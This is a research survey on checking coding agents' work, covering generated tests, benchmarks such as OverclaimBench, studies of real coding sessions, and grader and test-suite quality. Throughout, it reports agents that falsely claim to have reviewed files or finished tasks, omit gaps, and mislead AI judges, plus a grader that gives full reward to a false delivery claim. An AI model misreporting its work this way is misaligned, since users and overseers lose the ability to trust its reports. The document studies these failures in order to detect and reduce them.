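A test can fail on the old code and still be wrong. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the test may not be failing for the reported reason. The test may also depend on details of the agent's own patch. Xu and Wu found that, of the checks that failed on the old code and passed with the agent's patch, 26.9% failed with the developers' fix.

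Writing more tests does not seem to help much by itself. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 created test files for 2.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write test files, it solved 27 new tasks but failed 27 it had solved before. When they asked Kimi K2 Thinking not to write them, it used about half as many input tokens and solved 13 fewer of the 500 tasks, which could be chance or a real loss.

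Many of these files were not really tests. All five models whose files the researchers analysed wrote more lines that print a value than lines that check one. Printing values can still help an agent understand unfamiliar code. *REAgent* (2026), which describes a system that relies heavily on generated tests, reports that even imperfect tests can substantially improve bug fixing.

### What makes a test independent

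A test is independent if its expected answer comes from a source other than the programmer's reading of the task, such as a published standard, an older program, data from another system or the customer. The Linux kernel's `argv` list was independent in this sense, although nobody intended it as a test.

Asking a second agent to write the tests may not be enough. Sion and April point out that it can pick up the first agent's misreading from the code, the explanation or the existing tests. Two copies of the same model may also make the same mistake even if neither sees the other's work. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that, among about 650 partly correct programs, separately generated ones often had the same underlying faults. For one problem, many programs used a slow method instead of a direct calculation and failed the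 same tests with large inputs.

Organisational rules don't prevent shared blind spots either. The IEEE 1012 standard requires independent reviewers to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), two organisations could meet all three conditions but still use the same model and have the same blind spots.

Like hidden tests, independent tests can lose their value if the agent revises its code until they pass. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) therefore says that tests used this way no longer count as unseen validation.

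Tests written independently of the code can also be wrong. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports on tests that models wrote from the specification alone. The test suites from GLM-5.2 rejected 84% of wrong programs but accepted the correct human program only 42% of the time. Those from Claude Fable 5 accepted the correct program 56% of the time and rejected only 13% of wrong ones, though the 13% figure comes from just seven projects. When code and an independent test disagree, somebody still has to check the requirement to find out which is wrong.

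## Agents that report reviewing files they never opened

People also ask coding agents to review existing files, for example to look for security flaws before a release. A review produces no program to test, so the user often has only the agent's written report. If the agent reports that it read everything and found three problems, the user will probably assume that the other files are fine.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents review all the files they were asked to, and what they tell the user when they don't. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, each with planted defects, so the researchers could also check what an incomplete review had missed.

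| Task | Files counted | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review the settings of a cloud system | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its automatic response switched off |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 | A request can change many accounts but needs permission only for the first |
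| Check mathematical proofs before sign-off | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Plan two weeks of work from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A nightly backup reports success but has been failing for weeks |

The agent had to write a one-page brief and describe the scope of its review. The researchers broke no tools and withheld no files. They checked that each task's files fit in every tested commercial model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The proofs, the longest set, filled 76% of the smallest window.

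Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The eight commercial models worked in their makers' command-line tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, so the setup was close to ordinary use.

### How the transcript shows what an agent opened

To find out which files an agent had opened, the researchers searched the command output in its transcript for lines that appear in only one of the task's files. They counted a file as "touched" if at least one of its unique lines appeared in that output.

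Suppose only `calendar.py` contains the line `return year % 4 == 0`. If that line appears in the output of a command, the agent must have seen part of `calendar.py`. A line such as `import math` may appear in dozens of files, so it doesn't show which one the agent opened. A file's name in a folder listing doesn't show that the agent opened the file.

The researchers chose a very low standard, one line, to favour the agent. An agent that searches all the files for the word "password" gets credit for every file from which the search returns a line found in no other file. If a file still counts as untouched, the agent saw no such line from it, so it can't have read the file.

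An agent can touch a file without reading most of it. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol touched all 240 proofs but saw only 57% of their lines, then reported that it had read all 240. The benchmark counts this as a complete review, so it misses some exaggerated claims. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

### Four outcomes

Each run has one of four outcomes:

- *All files touched* (366 runs, 32.1%): the agent saw at least one unique line from every file.
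- *Gap admitted* (152 runs, 13.3%): the agent skipped some files and said that its review was partial.
- *Gap omitted* (213 runs, 18.7%): the agent skipped some files and didn't say so, but made no explicit claim to have read them.
- *False claim of a full review* (409 runs, 35.9%): the agent said it had read files in full, but the transcript shows that it never opened at least one of them.

Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). In 622 of those (80.4%), they either didn't mention the unopened files or falsely claimed a full review, and Smyth and colleagues call both misleading. False claims outnumbered the 366 complete reviews, so most claims of a full review would have been false even if agents had made one in every complete run.

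Some agents claimed to have read far more than they had opened. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Fable 5 wrote "I read the full service source" after opening 41 of the billing service's 100 files, and it missed all four defects.

A report can mislead by omission even when every statement in it is true. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. That was true, but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the agent, and Terra never opened 85 of the modules.

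Agents can also report clearly what they did not review. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it called the largest group of unread proofs "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

### Models that claim and models that omit

The table gives the number of runs with each outcome. Each model had 100 runs, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 40. The last column is the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report.

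| Model | All files touched | Gap admitted | Gap omitted | False claim | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
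| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

When Claude Opus 5 left a review incomplete, it always either admitted this or claimed to have read files that it hadn't. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, but in more than half of its runs it didn't mention that its review was incomplete. Grok-4.6 would rank as the most honest of the twelve models if only false claims counted. If omissions count too, about three-quarters of its reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The share was the same for Claude Fable 5, but nearly all of its misleading reports made false claims.

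A careful user may notice that a report from Grok omits the number of files it covers, and can ask. When Opus makes a false claim about that number, the question already seems answered, so the user would have to check the transcript to discover the error.

### What the unopened files contained

Smyth and colleagues checked whether each report identified each defect planted in its task:

| Outcome of the review | Defects missed |
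|---|---|
| All files touched | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Gap omitted | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| False claim of a full review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Gap admitted | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. They probably missed more because they read less of the code, not because of the false claim, which they wrote after the review. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the lines needed to identify them, and 1.8% when they hadn't.

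Agents that admitted they hadn't reviewed every file missed even more defects than those that made false claims, so an honest report isn't a sign of a thorough review. But it does let the user know that somebody still has to look at the other files.

The factor of 1.8 doesn't measure how much the agents would have gained by opening every file, because the groups contain different mixes of tasks and models. The proof task, for instance, produced a larger share of admissions, and its defects were harder to spot. When a task has many files and subtle defects, agents will tend to both review it incompletely and miss defects, even if reading more wouldn't have helped much.

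An agent can also read a defect without noticing it. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off, it sometimes approved the proof and restated the faulty step in its correct form. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the proof as written. Some of these reports also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any.

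### Requiring the agents to delegate

Many coding tools let an agent start *subagents* that do part of the work and report back. If reading is tedious for one agent, dividing the files among several might improve both coverage and the accuracy of the reports. To test this, Smyth and colleagues ran three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models on the same tasks, requiring subagents in 600 runs and forbidding them in another 600.

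| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

This is better evidence that more thorough reading finds more defects, because the researchers decided which runs used subagents and the mix of tasks was the same in both groups.

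With subagents, the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, so a user was less likely to receive one. But admissions that a review was incomplete fell from 66 to 12, and the report on an incomplete review was more likely to mislead. This comparison is not entirely fair, since the reviews that remained incomplete with subagents may have been harder. Claude Opus 5 had only six incomplete reviews with subagents.

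An agent that delegates may also not know which files its subagents skipped. The researchers count a file as touched if any agent saw it, but the main agent may have only its subagents' reports of what they read. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In such cases the false claim may have started with a subagent.

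The instruction not to delegate may have had an effect beyond preventing delegation. Claude Opus 5 never used subagents in the main experiment, where it touched every file in 39 of 100 runs. When told to carry out "all of the work yourself", it touched every file in 72. The two sets of runs may have differed in other ways, but users could easily try such an instruction.

### How far to trust the labels

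A program determines which files an agent opened, and an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, decides whether the report discloses that some files were never opened. The judge is given the report and the list of unopened files, but not the transcript. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight more times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report made a false claim or merely omitted the unopened files, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure. This shows that the judge is consistent, but it could still make the same mistake every time.

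Reading every file isn't always the best way to do a review. A human engineer might read the code that handles money and search the rest for known problems, so the 67.9% is not a failure rate. An agent that reviews selectively can avoid a misleading verdict by saying that it did. In one run, Claude Opus 5 explained that it had covered about 120 files of the payments service with targeted searches.

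Omissions are the most debatable part of the misleading total. They are relevant because the prompt asked the agents how they had scoped their reviews, but a reader might not take a list of topics covered as a claim that the agent opened every file. If omissions are excluded, the agents still made false claims in 52.8% of the incomplete reviews.

The benchmark compares the agent's report with the transcript and doesn't measure intent, so an agent that lost track of what it had opened gets the same label as one that knowingly invented a full review. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, which would fit the grader-following that Højmark and colleagues found, but they didn't test this. After its earlier model o3 made false claims about its actions, OpenAI tried to reduce such claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting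 failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

The rates also apply only to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues write that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so they used larger ones and spread the evidence across files. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models.

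### Misreporting in everyday use

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied logs of 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 projects. The researchers used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. Of the 16,118 episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, such as an agent saying a feature worked just before the developer replied that it didn't. Two people checked a sample of 200 episodes and judged 93% genuine.

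This category is broader than the false claims in OverclaimBench because it includes claims contradicted by the end state as well as by the transcript. The 22.58% figure is also a share of the episodes developers complained about, not of all reports, so it leaves out false reports that developers believed.

Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, although episodes overall became less frequent. The later months contained more command-line sessions, and inaccurate self-reports accounted for 26.7% of episodes in command-line tools, compared with 20.4% in code editors. Within each setting, the increase was not statistically significant, so the growing share doesn't establish that agents' reports got worse.

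Users describe the same problem on Reddit. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analysed 163,487 posts from forums about AI agents and coding tools, and sorted the 6,623 failures it found into 23 categories. In 10.3% of the failures, the agent had misrepresented what it did. One user had an agent edit 15 files and later discovered that it had reported updating one that it had not.

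The 10.3% doesn't measure how common the problem is, because people choose which failures to post about. When Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users descriptions of the failures and asked which they had encountered, the answers had almost no relation to the Reddit counts. The users also rated the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice, and they considered misrepresented actions both serious and hard to notice. Many said they would respond to misrepresentation by checking the agent's work themselves.

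### What the developers measure

AI developers publish *system cards*, which describe how they tested a new model. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 score "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers "coding deception" and a test with a broken search tool, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception".

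Good results on one test of honest reporting may not carry over to another. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's card says Claude Fable 5 summarised code dishonestly 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet on OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39% of its runs. Both figures can be right, since summarising code and reporting on a long review are different tasks.

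Newer models aren't always more honest. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a news report that OpenAI's own tests found the model twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen points out that the headline omits what OpenAI compared it with. Without a starting figure, the doubling could be from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%.

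In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags covered misaligned behaviour in general, so the lower rate doesn't show whether Astra reported its own work more accurately than Sol did.

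## Reports of success that the end state contradicts

OverclaimBench compares an agent's report with what the agent did, but a customer who asks for a refund cares whether the money arrives. If the agent says it sent the refund but the company's database has no record of one, the report is a false success.

### Checking claims against the database

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success on two benchmarks where a program can check the end state. In one of them, tau2-bench, agents handle customer service for an airline, a shop or a phone company, while a second model plays the customer. A program then compares the final state with the one the task required.

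Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. Advani classified each failure by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "has been processed" and "I'm unable". By this method, the agent claimed success in 616 of the failures (36%) and admitted failure in 753, and the other 361 were unclear. A human check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

In the other benchmark, AppWorld, coding agents operate simulated apps for email, shopping, music and payments. Tests then check whether the apps' data changed as the task required. The agent finishes by writing a status of "success" or "fail" to a database, so its report needs no interpretation. Advani used only the two agent designs that sometimes write "fail", because the other two wrote "success" whenever they finished. Advani also left out runs that stopped without a status.

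The agents failed 1,879 of the remaining runs and wrote "success" in 1,425 of those (75.8%). Advani's counts also show how much a reader could learn from the status:

| Status the agent wrote | Runs | Runs that had failed |
|---|---|---|
| "success" | 2,014 | 1,425 (70.8%) |
| "fail" | 454 | 454 (100%) |

Of all 2,468 runs, 76.1% failed. Runs with a status of "success" failed only slightly less often, at 71%. A status of "fail" was always right. These agents used models from around 2024, such as GPT-4o, and current models may do much better.

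Agents falsely reported success in 88.2% of their failures on the easiest tasks, 76.0% on tasks of middle difficulty and 70.1% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely reported success seem to have stopped too early, since they averaged 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks, the agents that falsely reported success made more calls, 51 compared with 34. Short tasks may also produce fewer error messages to warn the agent. Because the percentages are shares of failures, users may still receive fewer false reports on easy tasks if agents fail them less often.

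The share also varied with the kind of task. It was 94.5% for the music app Spotify and 65.2% for Amazon, where tasks involve placing orders and paying. Advani suggests that failures there are harder to hide. In tau2-bench, false successes made up nearly half of the failures for the airline and the shop but only 3% for the phone company, where the customer can check the result independently. This check may explain the low figure, but with only one such setting and 15 false successes, other differences could be the cause.

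### Why AI judges believe the reports

Developers often have a second model read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges on 295 tau2-bench transcripts, with five different prompts, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and giving it the full task specification did not help.

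Advani found that the judges took confident language as a sign of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges consistently rated failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 closer to "completed" when the agent confidently claimed success than when it admitted failure.

Hiding the confident closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's result only from 0.58 to 0.64, so the message can't be the whole explanation. The judge still had to work out from a long exchange what the final state should be and whether the agent had reached it.

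On AppWorld the judges saw only the list of calls. Advani concludes that they took long, complicated lists as evidence of completion, and cites a best AUROC of 0.54 as another failure. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 200 runs in this test had failed, half with a status of "success" and half with "fail", so a perfect judge would have answered "not completed" every time and scored 0.5. Scores well below 0.5 are more informative, because they mean the judge tended to rate runs with a false "success" status as more likely to be complete than runs marked "fail". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.37 from the calls alone, and 0.27 when the prompt added the task and a warning that calls which only read data can't change anything.

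A much simpler program did better on tau2-bench. It learned from labelled runs which words and pairs of words tend to accompany false success, and reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. If people can review 10% of all runs, the runs this program picks would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its alarms are false, and its AUROC fell below 0.7 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse.

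### When the judge can't see the result

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested whether such errors come from the judge or from the information it receives. In the pilot experiment, an agent repeatedly edited a website to attract more signups. A separate program, on a network the agent could not reach, simulated visitors and counted the signups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but signups did not rise in 56% of them.

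In one version, a stronger model decided whether to keep each edit. It read the pages, the changes and its own earlier decisions, but not the signup counts. It accepted nine edits, four of which reduced signups, and rejected three of the eight edits that increased them. One accepted edit added a styled banner and a list of benefits, and signups fell by 23.

The same judge then decided on edits for a page that had to meet five stated requirements, such as including an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. It could check these by reading the page, and it made no mistakes.

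Park and Choi partly built in this contrast by choosing how the simulated visitors would respond, which nothing on the page revealed. But a page doesn't show how real visitors will react either, so a more capable judge would still lack the information it needs. The signup count is also an imperfect measure. One of the three "wrong" rejections was of an edit that removed a verification step, and the judge sensibly objected that this would only add unverified signups.

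Park and Choi also describe a real deployment, in which an agent system ran an unnamed consumer web service for about six weeks. The system judged its own rounds of work, and a round passed if it produced a new way of analysing the problem. All 57 rounds it evaluated passed, while visits, signups, payments and search listings were zero or flat. The system recognised this stagnation, but analysing it also counted as progress. After an outside program began checking the real figures, the next rounds turned from analysis to releasing changes. This is a single anonymous case, so it can't show that the outside check caused the improvement.

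### When the agent has the evidence and ignores it

Agents also report success when the failure is visible to them. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, control simulated robot arms in tasks such as setting a table or lining up dominoes. Each agent decided when it had finished, and a program then evaluated the outcome from the objects' recorded positions.

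| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that ended in a claim of completion | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| Claims of completion that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| False claims that a fresh judge recognised | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| False claims made without another look | 69.7% | 92.1% |

The first two rows describe the same false claims. Most runs succeeded, so most claims of success were true, even though the agents rarely reported their failures.

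The fresh judge was GPT-6 Astra in a new conversation, given only the instructions and the last camera images the agent had received. It recognised most of the false claims and confirmed 95.4% of Claude Code's true claims and 98.7% of Codex's. Codex used the same model as the judge, so neither inadequate images nor an inability to interpret them can explain most of its false claims.

The comparison makes the judge look somewhat better than it is, because it covers only failures that the agent missed. Bai and colleagues also left out six tasks whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune, and one that neither agent solved. On the other 23 tasks, the evidence was usually sufficient, but the agent ignored it.

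In one run, Codex wrote that a domino had fallen but still declared the task complete. The judge pointed out that the fallen domino broke the chain.

Checking each movement barely changed how often the agent falsely claimed success. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks on whether the robot had grasped or placed an object, and ran 60 episodes in each of three conditions. The percentages they report imply 14 false claims without the checks, 13 when the agent saw the results, and 15 when the system also retried failed movements. Such checks can miss a failed task because a robot can place every domino where the agent intended and still leave a gap in the chain.

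### Coding agents that reported "Done"

Reports by coding agents can be harder to check because software has many end states, such as the files on one computer, the shared repository, and the version running in production. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) began with 1,221 of the inaccurate self-reports that Tang and colleagues had found in real coding sessions. They kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the error or corrected the claim. They compared the resulting 395 claims with the session records, which were good enough to classify 339 of them.

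Of those, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved. Yang and colleagues divide them into three subtypes, with two claims belonging to more than one:

- *Overstated completeness* (110 claims) means that part of the work is missing. One agent reported that all changes for a dropdown menu were in place, but the page's own controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes.
- *Overstated condition handling* (71 claims) means that the work fails in a situation it was supposed to cover. An agent raised the default number of search results from 100 to 20,000, but the page explicitly asked for 100, so the new default never applied.
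- *Intermediate results as functional proof* (56 claims) means that the agent drew too large a conclusion from a real step. A plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test with a simulated client. The agent said the plugin should start normally, and it hung on the user's next attempt.

The other claims misreported an observation, credited work to the wrong place or gave a faulty technical explanation.

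One agent overstated what it had completed on a pull request from a contributor's *fork*, a separate copy of the project. It merged the necessary changes, 225 tests passed, and it pushed (uploaded) the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch of the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the fork. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name, which didn't help, then discovered it was using the wrong repository. It pushed the work to the fork and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

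The merge, the tests and the first push all happened. More tests of the code would not have helped, because the code had gone to the wrong place. The hand-offs that cited a perfect test score while a component library was missing had a similar fault.

These 339 claims can't show how common false reports are, since they include only errors that a user noticed and an agent acknowledged. Yang and colleagues therefore examined a separate random sample of 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%). That figure covers all kinds of error, from a wrong count to a missing feature. The sessions come from public projects whose developers agreed to share their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

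In research, too, working code is only an intermediate result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents spent six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. An expert has to read a paper to judge whether it has answered its question, because no database records this.

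### Full marks for a false report

If a grader ignores what an agent tells the user, training gives the agent no reason to be truthful. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write training tasks for other models, and reports an example of this in a task written by Codex. The model had to deliver audio clips by an authorised route and report the delivery accurately.

In two attempts, the model tried to send the clips to a download tray before it had permission, and the tool refused. The model acknowledged the error in one attempt, but in the other it told the user that it had "prepared and delivered the bundle". In both attempts, it later obtained permission, delivered the clips to an approved place and received full reward. The grader checked the clips, the delivery receipt and the catalogue, but not the conversation.

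The end state was correct in both cases, so no check of it could have detected the false statement. The training method reinforces attempts that score higher than others at the same task, so when the scores are equal it favours neither the truthful reply nor the false one. If false statements helped a model finish a task, for example by keeping a simulated customer from complaining, this grader would not discourage them.

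Huang and colleagues show how their method repaired the grader of another task, which required a model to archive files before deleting them. The new grader checks the final files and the history of actions, so it can detect a file deleted before it was archived. It still doesn't compare the model's messages with that history. To reward truthful reports, a grader would have to check each message against the state of the task when the model sent it.

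### Three remedies

Checking the end state is the most direct remedy. In the pull request case, looking at the page would have been enough. But the check must cover the right object. Another agent in the study by Yang and colleagues pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but it named an older version of the program, and the new one had not started. Somebody also has to decide what the right state is, which is hard for an open-ended goal such as a better website.

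A second remedy is to require the complete, raw output behind each claim, directly from the tool. One agent ran Biome, which checks code for errors, and kept only the lines containing "Checked". It then reported "All clean" based on the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." Biome can print that line even when it has found errors. Showing the line beside the claim would have helped a careful reader, but the agent had already filtered out any error messages.

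Few users want to read all of that output, but a model can read some of it for them. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and their categories of error to check each claim against the session's records. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When simply prompted to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%. Both results are much better than those of the older judges in Advani's study, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

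The third remedy is to reward accurate reports of failure. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a success that the agent reports as a success and nothing otherwise. An agent that thinks it has probably failed should still report success, because admitting failure never earns anything. Now suppose that an admitted failure earns r points and a false success loses c points. If the agent believes it has succeeded with probability p, reporting success is worth p − (1 − p)·c on average, and reporting failure is worth (1 − p)·r. Reporting success pays only if

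p > (r + c)/(1 + r + c).

With r = 0.5 and c = 2.5, the agent should report success only if it is more than 75% sure. The reward for admitting failure has to stay well below the reward for success, or the agent could learn to give up on hard tasks.

Yang and colleagues propose scoring an agent's report separately from its work. For the same work, an accurate report should score higher than one that overstates the result or one that hedges everything. Hedging should score lower because an agent that loses points only for false claims could learn to say very little, like the models in OverclaimBench that left out what they had not read. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether such training makes reports more accurate. They also warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it, as happened when Baker and colleagues penalized written plans to cheat.

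Scoring that depends on the end state would also give agents a reason to check their work before reporting. Under the example's scoring, an agent that is 60% sure of success should report failure, for an expected 0.2 points. If it checks first and reports what it finds, its expected score rises to 0.8. Under the original scoring, it can expect 0.6 whether or not it checks, so checking doesn't raise its score unless it also fixes any problems it finds.

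## Testing the test suite, and proof as an alternative

An agent that checks its work before reporting still depends on the quality of the check. Test suites and graders are software too, so people can look for faults in them before relying on them.

### Planting faults and counting the kills

The standard method is mutation testing. A tool makes many mutants of a working program, each with one small fault, and counts how many the suite kills. Some changes make no difference to what the program does, so no test can kill those "equivalent" mutants. The refined score in *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) leaves them out:

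mutation score = killed / (created − equivalent).

Suppose the programmer has added the century rule to the leap-year function, which now reads

`return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`

but the suite still tests only 2023, 2024 and 2000. A tool might create these six mutants:

| Change to the function | Result with the three tests | A year that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The first 4 becomes 5 | Killed | 2024 |
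| `or year % 400 == 0` disappears | Killed | 2000 |
| The first 4 becomes 2 | Survives | 2022 |
| 100 becomes 200 | Survives | 1900 |
| `year % 100 != 0` becomes `True` | Survives | 1900 |
| The first `==` becomes `<=` | Survives | None |

The last mutant is equivalent to the original because the remainder is never negative, so the score excludes it. The suite kills two of the other five, a score of 40%. Adding tests for 1900 and 2022 raises the score to 100%.

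The suite can still miss real mistakes. A programmer who hears only that 1900 came out wrong might write `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900`. That version passes all five tests but gives the wrong answer for 2100. None of the six mutants resembles it, so the suite could miss this mistake and still get a perfect score.

The score is therefore a proxy too, and its value depends on how closely planted faults match real ones. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Fraser and Just, 2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants and found that developers who used mutation testing wrote more tests and left fewer mutants alive over time. Its evidence from past fixes of serious faults suggests that mutation testing would have reported a surviving mutant in the changes that introduced those faults. Earlier experiments, reviewed in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*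 (2018), found that carefully selected mutants give a good indication of how well a suite detects real faults. Faults planted by hand can make a suite look worse than it is.

A larger suite tends to kill more mutants and catch more real faults, so size alone could produce part of the link between the two. A surviving mutant is often more useful than the mutation score, because it can lead the programmer to a specific missing test.

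### An expected answer that changes with the fault

Mutation testing can also expose tests that look demanding but can't fail. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) gives an example from an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly a racetrack-shaped path called a holding pattern, whose width is twice the aircraft's turning radius. One test measured the width and allowed a 6% error.

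A mutant changed a speed in the simulator from 230 to 200 knots. The turning radius is proportional to the square of the speed, so the pattern shrank to (200/230)² = 0.76 of its correct width. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turning function, at the same wrong speed.

Tests of this kind killed only 12 of 46 mutants of the holding-pattern code. When Canedo kept the number of checks the same but took the expected values from outside that code, such as from published flight procedures, the tests killed 21. The analysis also showed that a test was missing, and writing it exposed two real defects in the deployed simulator. These results come from one author's work on one system, so they can't show how common such tests are.

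### Wrong programs that passed official contest tests

Programming contests have unusually careful tests. Organisers write hidden tests for each problem, and a program counts as correct if it passes them all. Developers also use these verdicts to train and evaluate language models.

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, audited the tests for 106 problems from the contest site AtCoder. Coding agents wrote up to 50 new test inputs per problem. They saw the problem statement and one human solution, but not the official tests or the programs to be tested. The researchers then ran the new tests on 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted.

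A different output doesn't prove that a program is wrong, since the new test may be at fault. The researchers therefore checked each case in several ways:

- Eight accepted human solutions established the expected output, and a larger sample of 80 voted on each disagreement. Simple programs that try every possibility settled disputes.
- A separate program, written from the problem statement alone, checked that the input was legal. If a problem promises a network without loops, a failure on a network with a loop proves nothing.
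- The failure had to recur when the researchers ran the program again, and it had to be more than a rounding difference.

Tests from one agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, initially flagged 746 programs. Ten of these had also been too slow on the official inputs, and 7 failures did not recur. The vote cleared another 125, and the outputs of 15 differed only in rounding. That left the 589 programs in the researchers' ledger, of which 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed. They make up 2.9% of the accepted programs and cover 74 of the 106 problems.

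Almost all of the 125 programs that the vote cleared came from a single problem, where the eight original solutions were in the minority. Without the larger vote, the audit would have called 123 correct programs wrong. The legality check had an even larger effect. Across all five agents, the researchers certified 906 programs as wrong and discarded 1,094 others that had failed only on illegal inputs. People reviewed a sample of 203 findings and overturned none.

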